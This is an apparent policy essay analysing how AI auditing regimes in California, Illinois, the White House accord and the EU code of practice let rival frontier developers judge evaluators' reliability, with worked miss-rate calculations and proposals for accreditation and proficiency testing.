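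Such an audit could reveal that a company breaks its own rules, which is useful evidence about its disposition. But each company writes its own rules, and some may be much weaker than others. Suppose one developer promises to delay any model that fails a demanding safety test, and another promises only to "consider" a delay. Both could release a dangerous model and still receive a clean audit, as long as the first had delayed the release as promised and the second had considered delaying it. A rival would have to read both frameworks alongside the audit reports to see the difference.

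Within 30 days of receiving an audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary. Because every large developer has this duty, rivals would notice a missing report, which makes a bad result harder to hide than under a voluntary scheme. The duty doesn't entirely prevent developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. The law firm suggests that developers run a trial audit before the duty begins. A sincere company would use the trial to find and fix its problems, but a racing company could use it to look for the most lenient auditor.

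The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including expertise in the safety of frontier models, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards. Those standards have developed over many decades for company accounts, but AI auditors have much less to follow. Citizen Portal reports that a witness for the California Chamber of Commerce argued at a hearing on AB 1405 that the field has no objective standards or professional frameworks for judging an auditor's quality. Until it has them, a developer and its rivals can disagree about whether an auditor is competent. Only the Illinois attorney general can take the matter to court under the act.

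The act sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In the running example, even with an evaluator that caught 80% of racing developers, the fine had to exceed 48% of the value of racing alone to make developers hold back. If racing alone were worth $1 billion, the fine would have to exceed $480 million. The act's penalties may make a company hire an auditor and publish its report, but they won't make it give up a lead.

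### The White House accord and company pledges

The accord of 29 September commits its signatories to audits but sets no penalties. President Trump signed it with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the National Law Review, it fits on one page and describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models, an internal team checks whether the monitoring works, an external auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board reads the auditors' reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

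The accord doesn't specify who qualifies as an independent auditor or what the auditor should test. It also doesn't require a company to publish the results, and it doesn't provide for a federal agency to supervise the arrangement. A board committee that doubted its auditor could ask questions or hire another, but a rival company with the same doubts would have nobody to ask and might not be able to see the results.

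In December the White House added dates. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports, quoting the White House statement, that the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. By the end of December they are to hire their auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls that monitor how well their models are aligned. These dates make it easier to see whether a company has done what it promised, but they don't help anyone judge whether the auditor it hired is any good.

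The joint signing made it common knowledge among the six companies that each has promised to hire an auditor. But each company will choose its own auditor, and its rivals are the ones who need to trust that choice. If A and B each named an auditor to examine both companies, as discussed earlier, A could rely on the auditor it named, but the accord doesn't give A the right to appoint an auditor for B. The signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and could use those meetings to agree on a list of auditors they would all accept.

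Anthropic and OpenAI have separately pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Amodei promised employee-like access. Similarly, more than 200 researchers and evaluators asked in a September letter for evaluators to have the same access as a company's own safety staff, Jefferson Public Radio reports. An embedded evaluator can notice things that a visitor with a list of documents would miss, but may not be free to publish them. METR had deep access to Anthropic's data, yet Anthropic could still redact METR's report. A pledge would be more useful to rivals if it stated what the evaluator may publish without the company's permission and how much notice the company must give before ending the evaluator's access.

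### Europe and Congress

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is also voluntary, though companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to have outside evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. They may skip this if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, experience of testing models, good information security and a willingness to protect trade secrets. Signatories explain their choice of evaluator to the EU's AI Office. If the office has doubts about a model, the AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate it or appoint independent experts to do so. This handles disagreement better than the American schemes do, but the code still defines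 qualified evaluators by their skills and precautions rather than their results.

The proposed FRONTIER Act would write testing requirements into US federal law. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, supports the bill, and that Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called for a committee vote in September. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". A federal duty to test would give evaluators more work and produce more reports to compare, but rivals would still have to decide how much to believe those reports.

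| Regime | What the public learns about an evaluator | Who can check its work | What happens if people disagree about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's register (AB 1405) | Certifications, services and procedures | The state agency, when it investigates | The agency can remove the auditor for breaking the rules |
| California's credential (SB 813) | The state's criteria for the credential | The state agency, from applications and yearly reports | The agency can withdraw the credential |
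| Illinois act | A redacted copy of the audit report | State officials who receive the report | The attorney general can sue the developer |
| White House accord | Whatever the company chooses to release | A committee of the company's board | The accord has no procedure |
| EU code of practice | Mainly summaries | The AI Office | The Commission can run its own evaluation |

### Registration, accreditation and measured accuracy

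None of these regimes requires anyone to measure how often an evaluator passes a racing developer. Registration establishes who an evaluator is and lets the state exclude it for misconduct. Accreditation adds someone else's judgement that the evaluator meets certain criteria, as California's credential will. Neither measures the evaluator's accuracy, which requires testing it on cases with known answers.

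Accreditation can still be useful without any measurement. Suppose half of evaluators are good and miss 25% of racing developers, while the other half are poor and miss 60%. A developer that picks an evaluator's report at random should expect a miss rate of 42.5%, well above the 36% limit for restraint in the running example. Now suppose an accrediting body approves 90% of good evaluators and 30% of poor ones. Of every 60 evaluators it approves, 45 are good and 15 are poor, so the expected miss rate falls to

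0.75 × 25% + 0.25 × 60% = 34%.

This miss rate is just low enough for restraint. But a sceptic who thinks the accrediting body approves 60% of poor evaluators would expect a miss rate of 39% and race. Developers now disagree about the accrediting body instead of the evaluators. That is some progress, because they have to judge only one body, which is easier to watch than many evaluators. But Heath's objection now applies to that body, and each developer has to consider what its rivals think of it.

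The calculation also assumes that racing developers get an ordinary accredited evaluator. If they can tell which accredited evaluators are poor and can choose their own, they will all hire a poor one and pass 60% of the time, compared with 34% if officials assign accredited evaluators at random. Having the state assign evaluators, as California's experts suggested, could therefore matter more than licensing them.

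### What an assurance level tells a rival

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels to show readers how thorough an audit was. They want all frontier developers to reach at least level 1, and the most advanced ones to aim for level 2 soon. At level 2, an auditor sees more non-public information than at level 1, relies less on the company's own statements, and considers more of the company's risks together. Each audit report would include the audit's level, scope, conclusions and reasoning.

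A level describes how much the auditor saw and how much it took on trust. It isn't an error rate, because auditors with the same access can differ in skill. Suppose an auditor passes every company unless it finds evidence of racing, and that auditors see 60% of such evidence at a lower level and 90% at a higher one. A skilled auditor that recognises 90% of the evidence it sees would miss

1 − (0.60 × 0.90) = 46%

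of racing developers at the lower level. A less skilled one that recognises only half of it would miss 55% at the higher level. A rival that looked only at the levels would trust the wrong auditor.

The level does set a minimum miss rate. An auditor that sees 60% of the evidence must miss at least 40% of racing developers, however skilled it is. This exceeds the 36% limit, so a rival shouldn't rely on the audit. At the higher level, restraint is worthwhile only if the auditor recognises at least 72% of the evidence it sees, and the level doesn't show whether it does. The level can therefore show that an audit is inadequate, but not that it is good enough. An agreed upper bound on q would help rivals most, and the level doesn't provide one.

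Level 4 comes closest to providing one, since an auditor at that level could rule out significant deception by the company. But somebody would still have to test whether level 4 audits achieve this, and nobody can until the methods exist.

Levels would still prevent some misunderstandings, such as mistaking a level 1 audit for an investigation of the whole company. Because the level appears in the report, all developers can know it and know that their rivals do. Even so, their private estimates of the audit's miss rate might differ widely.

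### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues also propose assessing auditors through an accreditation programme with several tiers and endorsements for particular specialities. They want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund independent studies of how good audits are, with public results. They also recommend a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval.

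Their model for this nonprofit is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the Sarbanes–Oxley Act created to oversee the auditors of American public companies. The PCAOB inspects some of each large firm's audits and reports how many had serious deficiencies. A similar report on AI auditors would be much better evidence than a certificate of competence, and everyone could read it.

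A deficiency rate doesn't measure how often auditors miss racing developers. An audit is deficient if the auditor didn't collect enough evidence to support its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be right. Suppose an inspector reviews 40 audits, eight of them of racing developers, and finds ten deficient. If all ten were audits of restrained developers, the auditor may have caught every racing one. If the ten included all eight racing developers and the auditor passed them, it missed every one. The deficiency rate is 25% in both cases. To find the miss rate, the inspector would have to repeat the audits thoroughly enough to learn which developers were racing, or test the auditor on cases with known answers.

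It also matters who runs such a body. One candidate is the US government's small centre for testing AI models, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. But by November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Two former officials said that the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that this will let politics influence its findings, while others think it could bring the centre more attention and money. If rival developers were divided in the same way, a test by the centre might widen their disagreement about an evaluator instead of ending it.

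A nonprofit with several sources of funding would be less exposed to one government, but more exposed to the companies if they provided most of the money. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists suggests a simpler check, in which evaluators share their work so that others can judge its quality. This requires no new institution, and competitors have a good reason to look for mistakes. But evaluators hope to work with one another and with the same few companies, so they may be reluctant to criticise each other in public.

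### Starting without error rates

BSA calls California's credential premature, and the Chamber of Commerce witness warned that a register without clear standards "will breed distrust". They have a point, because registered auditors must show their registration numbers in advertising, which customers may take as a sign of quality. A careful evaluator would then find it harder to stand out from a careless one. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that companies tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only because the law requires it.

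The argument for credentials is that nobody can yet measure evaluators' error rates, which would be a better standard. There are only a few frontier developers, most of what they keep secret never comes out, and there are hardly any tests of whether an evaluator can recognise a company's disposition. Accountancy faced a similar difficulty. New York began licensing public accountants in 1896, more than a century before the PCAOB published its first inspection reports, and investors still found audited accounts more useful than unaudited ones. In the earlier calculation, accreditation lowered the expected miss rate from 42.5% to 34% without anyone measuring errors. The signatories of the White House accord have also agreed to hire auditors by the end of December 2026 in any case, so delaying California's credential would leave the choice of auditor entirely to the signatories.

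This defence is more persuasive for insurers than for a developer that might permanently lose its lead by relying on one bad audit. For such a developer, the new laws' record-keeping rules may be their most valuable part. Registered auditors in California must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, and developers in Illinois must keep theirs for the life of the model plus five years. When an accident or a whistleblower later exposes a racing developer, investigators will be able to see who passed it and on what evidence.

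Such cases will accumulate slowly. Suppose five developers are audited every year for ten years, and one in five is racing, so that ten of the 50 audits concern a racing developer. If half of these ten cases become known and the evaluator missed one of the five, its apparent miss rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 72%, which is too wide for rivals to base a decision on.

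Tests with planted faults would produce results much sooner, and California may not need another law to require them, because the criteria SB 813 lists for the credential are only the minimum the agency must consider. The agency could add a proficiency test to the criteria it publishes in May 2027, and then publish each applicant's score. Such tests have limits, but the score would give developers a figure to argue about that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the evaluator's staff.
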